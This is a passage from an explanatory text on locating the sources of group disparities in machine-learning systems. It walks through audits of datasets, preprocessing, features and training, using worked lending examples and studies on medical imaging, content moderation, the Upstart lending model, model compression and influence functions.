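| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
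| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image size can reveal which camera or clinic produced the picture, though it has no medical meaning. The models could still detect the original size after the researchers had resized and cropped every image to the same dimensions.

To estimate how much harm a shortcut could do, Drenkow and colleagues planted an artificial marker that predicted cancer about as well as the real attributes did, trained a model, and then reversed the marker's meaning in the test images. The model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one, fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case because the marker was always visible and its meaning reversed completely, so a real change of clinic would usually do less damage.

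A shortcut can create a disparity between groups without directly involving race or sex. The researchers also examined notes from Johns Hopkins hospitals in which a model had to recognise stigmatizing language about patients. In two of three tasks, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex. But all the obstetrics patients were women, and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could perform differently by sex or race without using either.

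G-AUDIT's results are hypotheses about sources of bias. An attribute can score high because it is medically relevant, and it takes someone who knows the field to tell. The tool can also rank only the attributes that the dataset records. Rulers were not among those recorded for the skin images, so the audit could not have flagged them. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), did identify artefacts that were almost invisible in the images, in a test that used hundreds of trained models.

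A low score doesn't rule out every problem with data collection either. Skin colour had a utility of zero, which means only that it did not help to predict malignancy in this collection. The collection could still have too few images of dark skin for a model to learn from, and an auditor would need to plot a learning curve to find out.

### Outcomes known only for the people someone selected

Lenders usually see repayment only for applicants they approved, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. Collecting data on more approved loans does not solve it, because the missing outcomes all belong to applicants they refused.

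The most direct test is to approve a random sample of the people a lender would normally refuse, but that costs money and is not acceptable in every field. A judge, for example, can't release dangerous defendants as an experiment. But some decision-makers are often more lenient than others, and their cases show what happens to people whom stricter colleagues would have refused.

Suppose a lender assigns applicants to officers at random. A strict officer and a lenient one each receive 1,000 applicants from each group.

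| | Group A approved | Group A defaulted | Group B approved | Group B defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 600 | 90 (15%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| Lenient officer | 800 | 160 (20%) | 600 | 90 (15%) |
| Both together | 1,400 | 250 (17.9%) | 1,000 | 130 (13%) |

The combined records make group B look safer, with a default rate of 13% against 17.9%. But the default rate rises with the approval rate in both groups. In group B, the lenient officer approved 200 more people than the strict one and had 50 more defaults, so about 25% of those extra borrowers defaulted. If the trend continues in a straight line, approving everyone would produce a default rate of 25% in both groups. The groups carry the same risk, and group B looks safer because both officers set a higher bar for it.

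This test assumes that officers receive similar applicants, which random assignment ensures, and that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer would. If the two judge applicants differently, the extra 200 approvals don't correspond to a particular set of people. No officer has been observed approving more than 60% of group B, so the 25% figure also assumes that the straight line continues past that point. The prediction is more reliable when at least one officer approves nearly everyone.

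Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this approach in a 2022 study of bail decisions in New York City, where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. They compared judges with different release rates to estimate how many defendants of each race would have offended or missed court if judges had released everyone.

### The chest X-ray dispute

Faults in a dataset can make it hard to explain an obvious gap between groups, as research on chest X-rays shows. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested image classifiers on three large datasets and on one that combined several sources. The models wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy more often in under-served groups, which raised the concern that such systems could delay those patients' care.

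Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study could not attribute the gap to the models. Its researchers had split each dataset at random into training and test images, so any fault in how hospitals selected or labelled the images affected both parts. Bernhardt and colleagues argued that, without knowing those faults, it is hard to tell whether the gap comes from a biased model or from biased test data.

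A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), concerns other differences between the groups. Suppose a model misses 10% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones in both groups. If 80% of the sick patients in group A have severe disease, the model misses 16% of them. If only 40% of those in group B do, it misses 28%. Comparing only the overall rates would make it look as though the model underdiagnoses group B, even though it treats equally ill patients alike. The difference in severity might itself come from data collection, if the hospital X-rays people in group A only when they are very ill.

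Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a joint reply to both critiques. The measured gap remains despite the critiques, and a patient whom a model wrongly labels healthy may be harmed whatever the cause. But the objection to the causal claim is sound, because the original comparison, like any output audit, can't identify what caused the gap. If the recorded diagnoses are wrong more often in one group, the size of the gap may also be wrong. To settle the cause, researchers would need new test images from the patients a hospital serves, diagnoses from a more reliable source than the original reports, and a measure of each case's severity.

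*No Fair Lunch* (2023) sorts the possible faults in medical image datasets into differences between patient groups in how common a disease is, how it looks, and how people label it. These can produce similar gaps but call for different remedies. Differences in how common disease is may play a part in the X-ray results of a later study, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, which found a gap of around 20% in underdiagnosis rates between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Patient groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. A single cut-off can produce this pattern if one group's scores are generally higher than another's, as one might expect when disease is much more common at some ages. This would not explain a model that makes more errors of both kinds for the same group.

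### Testing rival explanations one at a time

A study of breast cancer scans is an example of a more systematic search for the cause. Models that outline tumours in scans tend to do worse for younger patients, and doctors often attribute this to denser breast tissue. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, examined 1,506 cases, each outlined by both an expert and an automated tool. They trained models under different conditions and measured the overlap between the models' outlines and the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1.

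| Training data | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert outlines, 349 patients per age group | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Automated outlines for some younger patients | 0.732 | 0.774 | 0.042 |
| Automated outlines for some older patients | 0.730 | 0.787 | 0.057 |
| Same mix of easy and hard cases in each age group | 0.732 | 0.768 | 0.036 |
| Automated outlines for everyone | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

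Each age group contributed the same number of patients, so unequal numbers can't explain the gap in the top row. Giving the groups the same mix of easy and hard cases barely changed the gap.

Parikh and colleagues also say that swapping the outlines for some patients had no meaningful effect, and they reject the idea that label quality drives the gap. The figures support this less well than the researchers suggest. Swapping the older patients' outlines widened the gap from 0.040 to 0.057, and they do not test whether that change could be due to chance. The swap was also a weak test of bad labels, because they replaced an outline only when two experts had rated the automated version "good" and it closely matched the expert one. When they used automated outlines for everyone, the gap grew by 66%.

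Label faults are still unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it appeared even when the model learned from expert outlines. Parikh and colleagues conclude that younger patients' tumours are inherently harder to learn. In the youngest group, tumours were 66% larger on average and varied 70% more in size. The researchers inferred this greater difficulty mostly by ruling out alternatives, and their measure of difficulty was crude. It depended largely on how well the automated tool had done, so two "hard" cases might differ a great deal.

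A shortage of records may still be part of the answer. Chen and colleagues note that a group whose features vary more can have higher variance error even when it has as many records as other groups. If younger women's tumours are more varied, 349 examples may be enough for older patients but too few for younger ones. Parikh and colleagues did not plot learning curves by age, which would show whether younger patients' scores keep improving as more of them are added to the training data, or level off below those of older patients.

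## How can one tell whether features or preprocessing are at fault?

The most direct check is to change one feature or processing step, rerun the pipeline and compare the decisions for each group. This shows how much the feature or step affects a disparity. Showing that it is faulty takes more evidence, because removing an accurate feature can also narrow a disparity.

### Why deleting the group column is not enough

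A lender that deletes the column recording each applicant's group can still have unfair features, because at least three faults can remain.

A feature can act as a proxy for group membership. If most people in group B live in a few postcodes, the model can use postcode much as it would have used group. Deleting the group column may even make the model rely more on postcode, because postcode is then the best remaining source of the same information.

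A feature can also be less accurate for one group. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in each group have steady incomes, and the lender approves everyone whose file shows a steady income. The files are right for 90% of people in group A but only 70% in group B, perhaps because more people in group B are paid in cash.

| Group | Steady income, approved | Steady income, refused | Unsteady income, approved | Unsteady income, refused |
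|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| B | 35 | 15 | 15 | 35 |

The lender approves half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1. But it refuses 30% of the steady earners in group B and 10% of those in group A. Its rule never used the group column, so deleting that column would not change its decisions. To find the fault, an auditor could compare the files with payslips for a random sample from each group.

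The third fault is in preprocessing. Engineers might delete the records of all past borrowers who have no credit score, which removes 5% of group A's records and 30% of group B's. The model then learns about group B mainly from people with long credit histories. An auditor can find the loss by counting each group's records before and after every step, but must restore the records and retrain the model to learn whether the loss affects the model's decisions.

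### Replacing one step at a time

Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, turned that last idea into a general method. They train a pipeline on 70% of the data, then train a copy that leaves out one step and keeps the others in the same order. If the pipeline can't run without the step, they substitute a standard alternative. They then compare the two versions' predictions for each person in the remaining 30%. They repeat this ten times because the random split and the training can both affect the results.

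Let *g* be the number of people in a group whose decision the step changes from unfavourable to favourable, *l* the number whose decision it changes the other way, and *n* the size of the group. With A as the advantaged group and B as the disadvantaged one, the step's effect is

(*g*_B − *l*_B)/*n*_B − (*g*_A − *l*_A)/*n*_A.

Suppose the lender tests its deletion of incomplete files on 1,000 people from each group. In group A, the deletion turns 20 refusals into approvals and 10 approvals into refusals, which raises the approval rate by 0.01. In group B, it turns 15 refusals into approvals and 65 approvals into refusals, which lowers the rate by 0.05. The effect is −0.05 − 0.01 = −0.06, a shift in the approval gap of six percentage points against group B. Biswas and Rajan define similar measures for error rates.

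This number equals the change in the gap between the two groups' selection rates. Biswas and Rajan report some pipelines in which the two figures have opposite signs, which can't happen if both come from the same predictions. Different training runs may explain the mismatch.

Biswas and Rajan applied the method to 69 steps in 37 pipelines, most of them from Kaggle, a website where people share data and code. The pipelines used five public datasets on credit risk, income, bank marketing, reoffending and survival on the Titanic. They also tried common steps from software libraries with several kinds of model.

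| Processing step | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Deleting records with missing values | Added bias in two Titanic pipelines; filling in average or typical values did better |
| Building new features from old ones | Often had a large effect |
| Turning categories into numbers | Numbering the categories added bias in two datasets; giving each category its own column did not |
| Resampling to balance outcomes | Had the largest effects of the library steps, and increased bias in three of four datasets |
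| Keeping only the most predictive features | Often increased bias |
| Rescaling features | Usually had little effect |

Incomplete records are common. They made up 7.4% of the income data and 20.2% of the Titanic data. Three popular fairness toolkits deleted such records, so an auditor who used one could introduce bias while looking for it.

Some other effects are harder to interpret as faults. In one Titanic pipeline, extracting titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names widened the gap between predictions for men and women, but it also improved performance. Women did survive at a much higher rate, so whether the step counts as a source of bias depends on the benchmark used to judge it.

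The choice of comparison can matter even within one pipeline. In a credit-risk pipeline, one step compressed the 20 original features into two summary features, while a parallel step selected the six most predictive of the original features. Women received favourable predictions at a rate 0.5 percentage points above men's when both steps were included, but 11.7 points below men's when both were removed.

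Biswas and Rajan attribute the change to the step that picks six features, which turned favourable predictions into unfavourable ones for 1.1% of women and 3.6% of men. Those figures imply a shift of only 2.5 points. The two comparisons differ because removing this step alone leaves the model with the two summary features, while removing both steps restores all 20 originals. On these figures, the step improved women's relative position by making predictions worse for a larger share of men, and no women benefited in absolute terms.

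Results for one pipeline may not carry over to another. Rescaling the credit-risk features had opposite effects on fairness in two pipelines, one with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and one with a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies people by their similarity to others. Rescaling changes which people count as similar, so an effect on the nearest-neighbour model makes sense. It should barely affect a random forest, which depends on the order of each feature's values and not their scale. The random forest result may be mostly noise, since the dataset has only 1,000 records. An auditor can check by training the unchanged pipeline twice with different random seeds and seeing how much the fairness gap changes.

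Whether a preprocessing step appears to affect fairness can also depend on which groups the auditor compares. One pipeline Biswas and Rajan tested, which predicts reoffending, drops a larger share of men's records than of women's. They found that this filtering had almost no effect on fairness, but they compared racial groups on this dataset, so we can't tell from their result whether the filtering affected the gap between men and women.

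They also suggest countering a biased step with a later step that pushes the gap the other way. This can reduce the disparity in the final decisions, but it leaves the lender with two distortions that may stop cancelling out when the mix of applicants changes.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) presents FairPrep, a framework that similarly trains models on original and processed versions of a dataset and compares their fairness and performance. It tests processing techniques meant to make models fairer, whereas Biswas and Rajan tested ordinary steps that engineers use for other reasons. FairPrep adds a useful check by repeating the comparison at different decision thresholds, since a step might have no effect on approvals at one threshold and a large effect at another.

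### A text limit that cuts more from Vietnamese videos

Processing can also discard part of each record. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (Subasi and Chudziak, 2026) studies this in MTikGuard, a research system that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt the system from its published description because its developers had not released the processed training data. MTikGuard combines a video's speech and on-screen text into one passage and keeps only the first 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One part then analyses the text, another analyses the images, and a final layer combines the two.

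The researchers tested 790 clips, of which 482 were in Vietnamese and 234 in English. Their software could not confidently identify a language in the other 74. The median Vietnamese clip kept 57.4% of its text, compared with 76.2% for the median English clip. The difference was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests).

Subasi and Chudziak attribute the difference to tokenization, because Vietnamese needs 6.9% more tokens per character. That increase is too small to explain most of the difference, since an English clip that needed 6.9% more tokens would still keep about 71% of its text. The Vietnamese clips probably also contained more text. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the amount of text (*p* = 0.18), but this doesn't show that the amounts were equal.

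The audit could not establish a difference in the system's decisions. The table shows how often it wrongly flagged clips that were safe.

| Language | Safe clips | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 14 (9.9%) |
| English | 46 | 4 (8.7%) |
| Not identified | 12 | 2 (16.7%) |

The largest gap, about eight percentage points, is between English clips and those with no identified language. The second group has only 12 safe clips, so a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59). The test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if the system wrongly flagged about 45–50% of safe clips with no identified language.

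However, the result about lost text concerns Vietnamese and English, whose rates of wrongful flags differed by only 1.2 points. The test could reliably have detected a difference only if the Vietnamese rate had reached about 27–30%. The audit therefore found an inequality in what the system reads, but did not show that it causes unequal decisions or that the decisions are equal.

The limit may change few decisions, since no language group's error rate moved by more than about two points when the researchers removed either the speech or the on-screen text. They did not retrain the system with a larger limit and compare its decisions on the same clips, which would be a better test.

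Subasi and Chudziak also found that the internal data from the system's text-analysis part strongly reveal a clip's language, while those from the image part do not. This is weak evidence of a fault, because software that reads several languages naturally represents them differently. The researchers acknowledge that the system may encode information it does not use.

### Changing the inputs and watching the score

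An auditor who can't retrain a model may be able to query it with altered files, as described earlier. If *s*(*x*) is the score for the real file and *s*(*x*′) the score for the altered one, the features' effect on that person's score is *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′).

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* audits a simulated hiring system. The system is a model trained on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, and a prediction of high income counts as a decision to advance a job applicant. The audit changed each person's recorded sex, race and age group to those of the advantaged groups. One rejected applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance.

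The change reversed 8.0% of decisions in the test data, but only 0.9% of all decisions changed from reject to advance. The tool scored 0.963 out of 1 at identifying which decisions would reverse. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's signal and the correct answers both come from the same alteration of the same files.

Reversing all the flagged decisions raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449, still far below 0.8. The rest of the gap came through features that the audit had left unchanged as legitimate qualifications, such as education and working hours, which also differ between men and women. In a second test, on reoffending data, changing Black defendants' recorded race altered their scores by only 1.21 points on average. The gap in favourable predictions between Black and white defendants was 27 percentage points, so very little of it came from the model's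 direct use of race.

These results show that the answer depends on which features the auditor changes, and that someone has to decide which features count as legitimate. Neither education nor working hours has been shown to be a faulty feature.

Overlapping features can also hide each other's effects. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who lives in a certain postcode or uses a certain bank branch, and nearly everyone in that postcode uses that branch. For an applicant who does both, changing only the postcode or only the branch has no effect, because the other still triggers a refusal. Changing both would reverse the decision, so an auditor who tests one feature at a time would wrongly clear them.

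Changing one feature can also produce a record that no real person could have. If an auditor changes a 60-year-old's age to 30 but leaves 35 years of work experience in the file, the model scores a case unlike any in its training data, and the result may reveal little about how it treats real 30-year-olds. Changing the work experience too would make the file more realistic, but the auditor would need to know how experience normally varies with age. The auditor also could no longer attribute the whole change in score to age.

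### The Upstart investigation

The investigation of the lender Upstart described earlier tested for proxies and searched for a less discriminatory model. Although Upstart's model did not use race as an input, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants' rate. Upstart did not know applicants' race, so it estimated race from their surnames and where they lived.

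We can't tell from the investigation whether Upstart's original education features caused a disparity, because Upstart changed them before testing started. It switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes, with an adjustment so that colleges serving mainly one minority group had the same average as other colleges. In its 2021 report, Relman Colfax said it had not tested the effects of these changes.

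The investigators looked for what lawyers call a *close proxy*, a feature that helps a model solely or largely because it is correlated with a protected characteristic such as race or age. They first trained simple models to guess the characteristic from Upstart's features. The features helped the models guess whether someone was at least 62. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy, these guesses scored 0.557, compared with 0.062 for guesses that used no features.

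The investigators tested whether the suspect features, which included year of graduation, did anything besides reveal age. They trained the lending model with and without those features, separately for borrowers under 62 and borrowers aged 62 and over. A feature that helps only by separating older from younger people should not improve predictions within either group. The suspect features improved predictions in at least one group.

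Relman Colfax concluded that these features were probably not acting as proxies for age. The tests support only the conclusion that age does not account for all of their value. The improvements were small, so age could still account for most of it. The tests also covered each feature separately, so they could have missed a combination that acts as a proxy.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report in the series, repeats the earlier finding of no close proxies for race alongside the disparity in approvals. Both can be true because a feature can be a useful predictor within every racial group and still lower one group's approval rate if its members have less favourable values for that feature.

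The investigators searched for a less discriminatory model by varying both the training settings and the set of features. According to Black and colleagues, the investigators ruled out techniques that use race to change how a model trains, apparently because of legal concerns. Comparing finished models by race avoids some of those concerns, because the model never receives the applicant's race.

Relman Colfax focused on two alternatives. The changes below are relative to Upstart's existing model, and a higher error score means less accurate predictions.

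| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Lenders' and investors' expected profit | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The profit estimates assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, which Relman Colfax disputes. The firm favoured Model 2 because its increase in error was within the 10-point margin of uncertainty in the existing model's performance. Upstart rejected this standard and argued for comparing the two models directly on the same data, which can detect smaller differences in accuracy. They had not resolved the dispute when the investigation ended in 2024.

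Even if Model 2 had been just as accurate, its success would not prove that the removed features caused the original disparity. The search could change many features and the training settings together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one change. The public report does not list the removed features.

Removing an accurate feature can also make up for an error elsewhere. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a short credit history or a recorded late payment. Of 100 applicants in group A, 20 have short histories and another 10 have late payments. Of 100 in group B, 30 have short histories and another 30 have recorded late payments, but 20 of those 30 actually paid on time.

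| Change | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 40 | 0.57 |
| Stop using length of credit history | 90 | 70 | 0.78 |
| Correct the late-payment records | 70 | 60 | 0.86 |

An investigator who searched only over subsets of features could find the first improvement but not the second. The lender might reasonably adopt the resulting less discriminatory model, but that model would still wrongly refuse 20 people in group B, even though the credit histories were accurate.

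A feature may still be at fault even if removing it doesn't produce a better model, because another feature may take its place when the model is retrained. To learn which of the features removed from Upstart's model mattered, investigators could put them back individually and in groups, retraining each time with the same settings. They would also need to check the accuracy of the features that stayed in the model and the repayment records it learned from.

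## How can one tell whether training is at fault?

Training is one of the easier stages to test, because an engineer can repeat it on the same data with one choice changed. If the disparity changes by more than it varies between repeated runs of the original training, that choice contributes to it. The result can still be hard to interpret, because some training choices add to the disparity mainly when the data also has a weakness.

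### Changing one choice at a time

An engineer can vary the type of model, the *loss function* (the measure of error that training is designed to reduce), *regularization* (a penalty on complexity), compression of the finished model, and the threshold that turns scores into decisions. Each can affect groups unequally. A loss averaged over all records gives a group with 5% of the records 5% of the weight. Regularization makes a model less likely to use a feature that helps with only a few people, which could explain why the invented lender's model did not use its second-job column.

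Suppose the lender wants to know whether strong regularization widens the gap in true positive rates between groups A and B. It trains ten models on the same file, five with each setting. Each run has its own *random seed*, a number that determines the model's starting values and the order in which training uses the records.

| Regularization | Gap in five runs (percentage points) | Average |
|---|---|---|
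| Strong | 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 14 |
| Weak | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 10 |

The averages differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 1 point, so random differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the gap. A lender that trained only one model of each kind could have found anything from no difference (12 against 12) to 8 points (16 against 8). But all ten models share the same training file and test borrowers, so varying the seed doesn't show whether the result would hold for other people. To learn that, the lender should also resample both the training file and the test borrowers.

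The effect of the threshold needs to be separated from the effect of regularization. Regularization tends to pull scores towards the average, so with a fixed threshold, a strongly regularized model may approve fewer people even if it ranks them in the same order. The lender can avoid this by setting each model's threshold so that every model approves the same number of people. It can then vary the threshold without retraining and see how the gap changes.

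Even a reliable change in the gap doesn't prove that training is at fault. The natural benchmark is a model that predicts at least as well from the same data. If weak regularization narrows the gap because the model recognises more of group B's repayers, strong regularization was a source of bias. If it narrows the gap only because the model misses more of group A's repayers, the lender has harmed one group and helped nobody. If nothing changes, the lender has ruled out only the alternative it tried. The lender can use the learning curves described earlier to help choose what to try next. When extra records stop helping, a more flexible model may still reduce the gap, unless the remaining gap comes from noise.

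### Disparity beyond the labels

An engineer can also compare a model's predictions with the labels it learned from. *Bias amplification* is disparity in the predictions beyond the disparity in the recorded labels. If 60% of group A and 45% of group B repaid according to the records, a gap of 15 points, and the model predicts repayment for 70% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 30 points, then the model amplifies the disparity by 15 points.

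As an extreme example, suppose the only useful feature reveals which group a person belongs to. The best available scores are then 60% for everyone in group A and 45% for everyone in group B, the same 15-point gap as in the records. But if the lender approves anyone who is more likely than not to repay, it approves all of group A and none of group B, so the threshold turns a 15-point gap in scores into a 100-point gap in approval rates.

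*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found in controlled experiments that models amplified bias mainly when they could recognise a person's group more easily than the outcome they were supposed to predict. The amount of amplification was also correlated with the model's accuracy, capacity and overconfidence, and with the amount of training data. It could vary greatly during training, so a single measurement may depend on when training stopped.

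In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) found another cause in gradient descent, the usual method of training a model by many small adjustments. When data are scarce, it can give too much weight to features that are only moderately predictive. Removing selected features reduced the bias amplification without harming accuracy, which is good evidence that training was responsible. However, they measured whether a model predicted an outcome, such as default, more often than it occurs, not whether its predictions differed between groups of people. This overprediction would become a group disparity if the overweighted features were more common in one group.

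The choice of measure matters too. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) showed that an influential 2017 metric did not account for differences in how common each group is. It also failed to separate different kinds of amplification, such as amplification in guessing an activity from someone's gender and in guessing gender from the activity.

A model that doesn't amplify bias can still have learned from bad data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, points out that removing amplification reduces a model's bias only to the level already in its training set. For example, a model that exactly reproduces the lender's unevenly monitored payment records has zero amplification but still refuses good payers in group B. Finding amplification doesn't rule out the data as a cause either. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) notes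 that earlier research had traced amplification to properties of the dataset as well as to how engineers build the model.

### Is bias only a data problem?

Sometimes a model is biased only because its data is, and engineers can fix the data and leave the training alone. When Obermeyer and colleagues replaced the cost label in the health-care study and kept the training method, the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled.

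The computer scientist Sara Hooker has argued against the general claim. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) summarises her argument that choices made to maximise overall accuracy can raise error rates for under-represented groups, and that some choices do so more than others. One example is early stopping, in which engineers end training before the model fits its data too closely. If a model learns common patterns first, stopping early will leave the rare ones unlearned.

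Compression allows a fairly clean test of the claim, because it changes a finished model without changing the training data. *Quantization* stores the model's numbers less precisely, and *pruning* deletes some of its connections or layers. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) found that widely used quantization and pruning methods amplified bias. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) linked the increase to greater uncertainty in the pruned models' outputs. It also found that models were significantly less susceptible if their earlier training had taught them a shared internal representation for several tasks.

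Later results were mixed. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, review some studies in which moderate quantization made models fairer and others in which it reduced stereotyping but increased unfairness on practical tasks. Their own experiment helps explain why results might conflict. They applied 11 compression methods to three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters and tested, among other things, how often each model preferred an answer that matched a gender stereotype about jobs.

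Storing one model's numbers at 3-bit precision with a method called OmniQuant raised its preference for stereotypes by about 6 percentage points on male examples and lowered it by about 4 on female examples. The overall change was near zero. Deleting 15% of the same model's layers produced shifts of about +7 points on male examples and −9 on female examples. A researcher who looked only at the overall score could have concluded that compression was harmless.

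The study's most dramatic figures deserve less weight. With one pruning method, stereotyping about secretaries fell by 53.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 14.1 to 77.7 points. Wu and colleagues also chose this as the worst case among many occupations, and the largest of many noisy estimates is usually exaggerated. They report a rise of 37.5 points for Down's syndrome in another model, but the interval includes zero.

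Even so, the disparity changed while the training data stayed the same, so bias can't come only from data. The data may still matter a great deal, since a model has to get its stereotypes from somewhere. The invented figures below show how data and training can interact. They give the gap in error rates between two groups, in percentage points.

| Training data | Full-size model | Compressed model |
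|---|---|---|
| Group B has 5% of the records | 4 | 12 |
| Group B has 50% of the records | 1 | 2 |

Compression adds 8 points to the gap when the data are unbalanced but only 1 point when they are balanced. Balancing the data removes 10 points from the compressed model's gap but only 3 from the full-size model's. An engineer who starts with the compressed model and the unbalanced data could remove most of the gap by changing either one. If they tested only one of these changes, they would blame whichever one they tested.

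### Tracing a disparity to single records

The engineer can test the records with the same kind of experiment, by keeping every training choice fixed, removing a record, retraining, and measuring the disparity again. Doing this for each of a million records would usually take too long, so researchers estimate the result with *influence functions*. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) apply them to fairness in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*.

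Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let ℓ(*z*, θ) be the loss on record *z*. Training on *n* records finds the parameters θ\* that minimise the average loss

*J*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*zᵢ*, θ).

At a minimum the slope is zero, so the gradient ∇*J*(θ\*) = 0. (A gradient is the list of slopes with respect to each parameter.)

Now give one record *z* a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises *J*(θ) + εℓ(*z*, θ). The best parameters shift by some small amount Δ, and the slope at the new minimum must again be zero:

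∇*J*(θ\* + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(*z*, θ\* + Δ) = 0.

For a small shift, ∇*J*(θ\* + Δ) is approximately ∇*J*(θ\*) + *H*Δ. Here *H* is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. The first of those terms is zero. Ignoring products of the two small quantities ε and Δ leaves *H*Δ + ε∇ℓ(*z*, θ\*) ≈ 0, so

Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ\*).

Each record starts with a weight of 1/*n*, so removing *z* means setting ε = −1/*n*. The parameters then shift by (1/*n*)*H*⁻¹∇ℓ(*z*, θ\*). To get the effect on a fairness measure *F*, multiply this shift by the measure's own gradient:

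change in *F* ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*F*(θ\*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, θ\*).

The last factor measures how strongly the record pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is larger where the loss curve is flat. The first gradient measures how much that change affects fairness. If *F* is the size of a gap, a negative result means removing the record would narrow the gap.

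The formula is easy to check on a model with one parameter. Let θ be group B's estimated repayment rate, which training sets to the average of 100 records, 50 of them repaid. With a loss of ½(*y* − θ)², where *y* is 1 for a repayer and 0 for a defaulter, the Hessian is 1 and a defaulter's loss gradient is 0.5. The formula predicts that removing one defaulter raises θ by 0.5/100 = 0.005. The actual increase is 50/99 − 50/100, or about 0.00505. If the fairness measure is group A's fixed rate minus θ, it falls by the same amount.

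The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single minimum, which is true of some simple models but generally not of neural networks. The fairness measure must also be smooth. A selection rate changes in jumps as people cross the threshold, so engineers normally replace it with something like the average predicted probability.

### Searching for harmful groups of records

One record rarely matters much, and a list of 500 influential records would be hard to interpret. Pradhan and colleagues therefore built Gopher, a system that looks for groups of records with something in common. It defines a group's responsibility as the share of the disparity that would disappear if an engineer removed those records and retrained the model. The search works as follows:

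1. List the groups that a single condition defines, such as "female" or "aged 45 or over", and discard those with less than a minimum share of the records, such as 5%.
2. Combine conditions to form narrower groups. Keep a narrower group only if it has more responsibility than either of the two groups that produced it.
3. Repeat until no new groups qualify.
4. Rank the groups by responsibility divided by their share of the records, skipping any that largely overlap with a higher-ranked group.

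Adding up the influences of individual records works poorly for large groups, because the effect of removing one record depends on which others remain. Gopher can use a second-order formula that accounts for some of this dependence. When the group contains less than 10% of the records, such estimates can be thousands of times faster than retraining.

The table gives the top-ranked group in each of three public datasets. The reductions come from retraining the model without those records. The disparity is the difference in favourable predictions between age groups in the first row, men and women in the second, and racial groups in the third.

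| Data and model | Records removed | Share of records | Reduction in disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, logistic regression | Women aged 45 or over | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| US income, neural network | Men with bachelor's degrees in private-sector jobs | 7.9% | 12.0% |
| New York police stops, logistic regression | Black people under 25, stopped outdoors, who did not fit a relevant description | 16.9% | 25.6% |

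The credit result is striking, but the dataset has only 1,000 people, so the group has about 50 at most. For the neural network, the estimates fell far below the true effects, so Gopher may have missed more important groups.

Even an accurate estimate identifies only which records affect the disparity, and those records may be correct. In the German data, the older people in the top groups were mostly labelled as good credit risks. Removing them narrows the gap by weakening the link between age and credit, but they may really have repaid their loans. Gopher can also generate changes to records instead of removing them. For the first group, changing the women's age to under 45 and their sex to male reduced the disparity by 42%, but such changes don't correct the data.

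The income data have a more plausible fault. Pradhan and colleagues report, from other research on the dataset, that it lists household incomes for married people, which favours men because more of the married people in it are men. Removing all the married people nearly eliminates the disparity. Gopher's ranking can miss such a widespread fault because it favours small groups, and married people, with about 47% of the records, did not reach the top.

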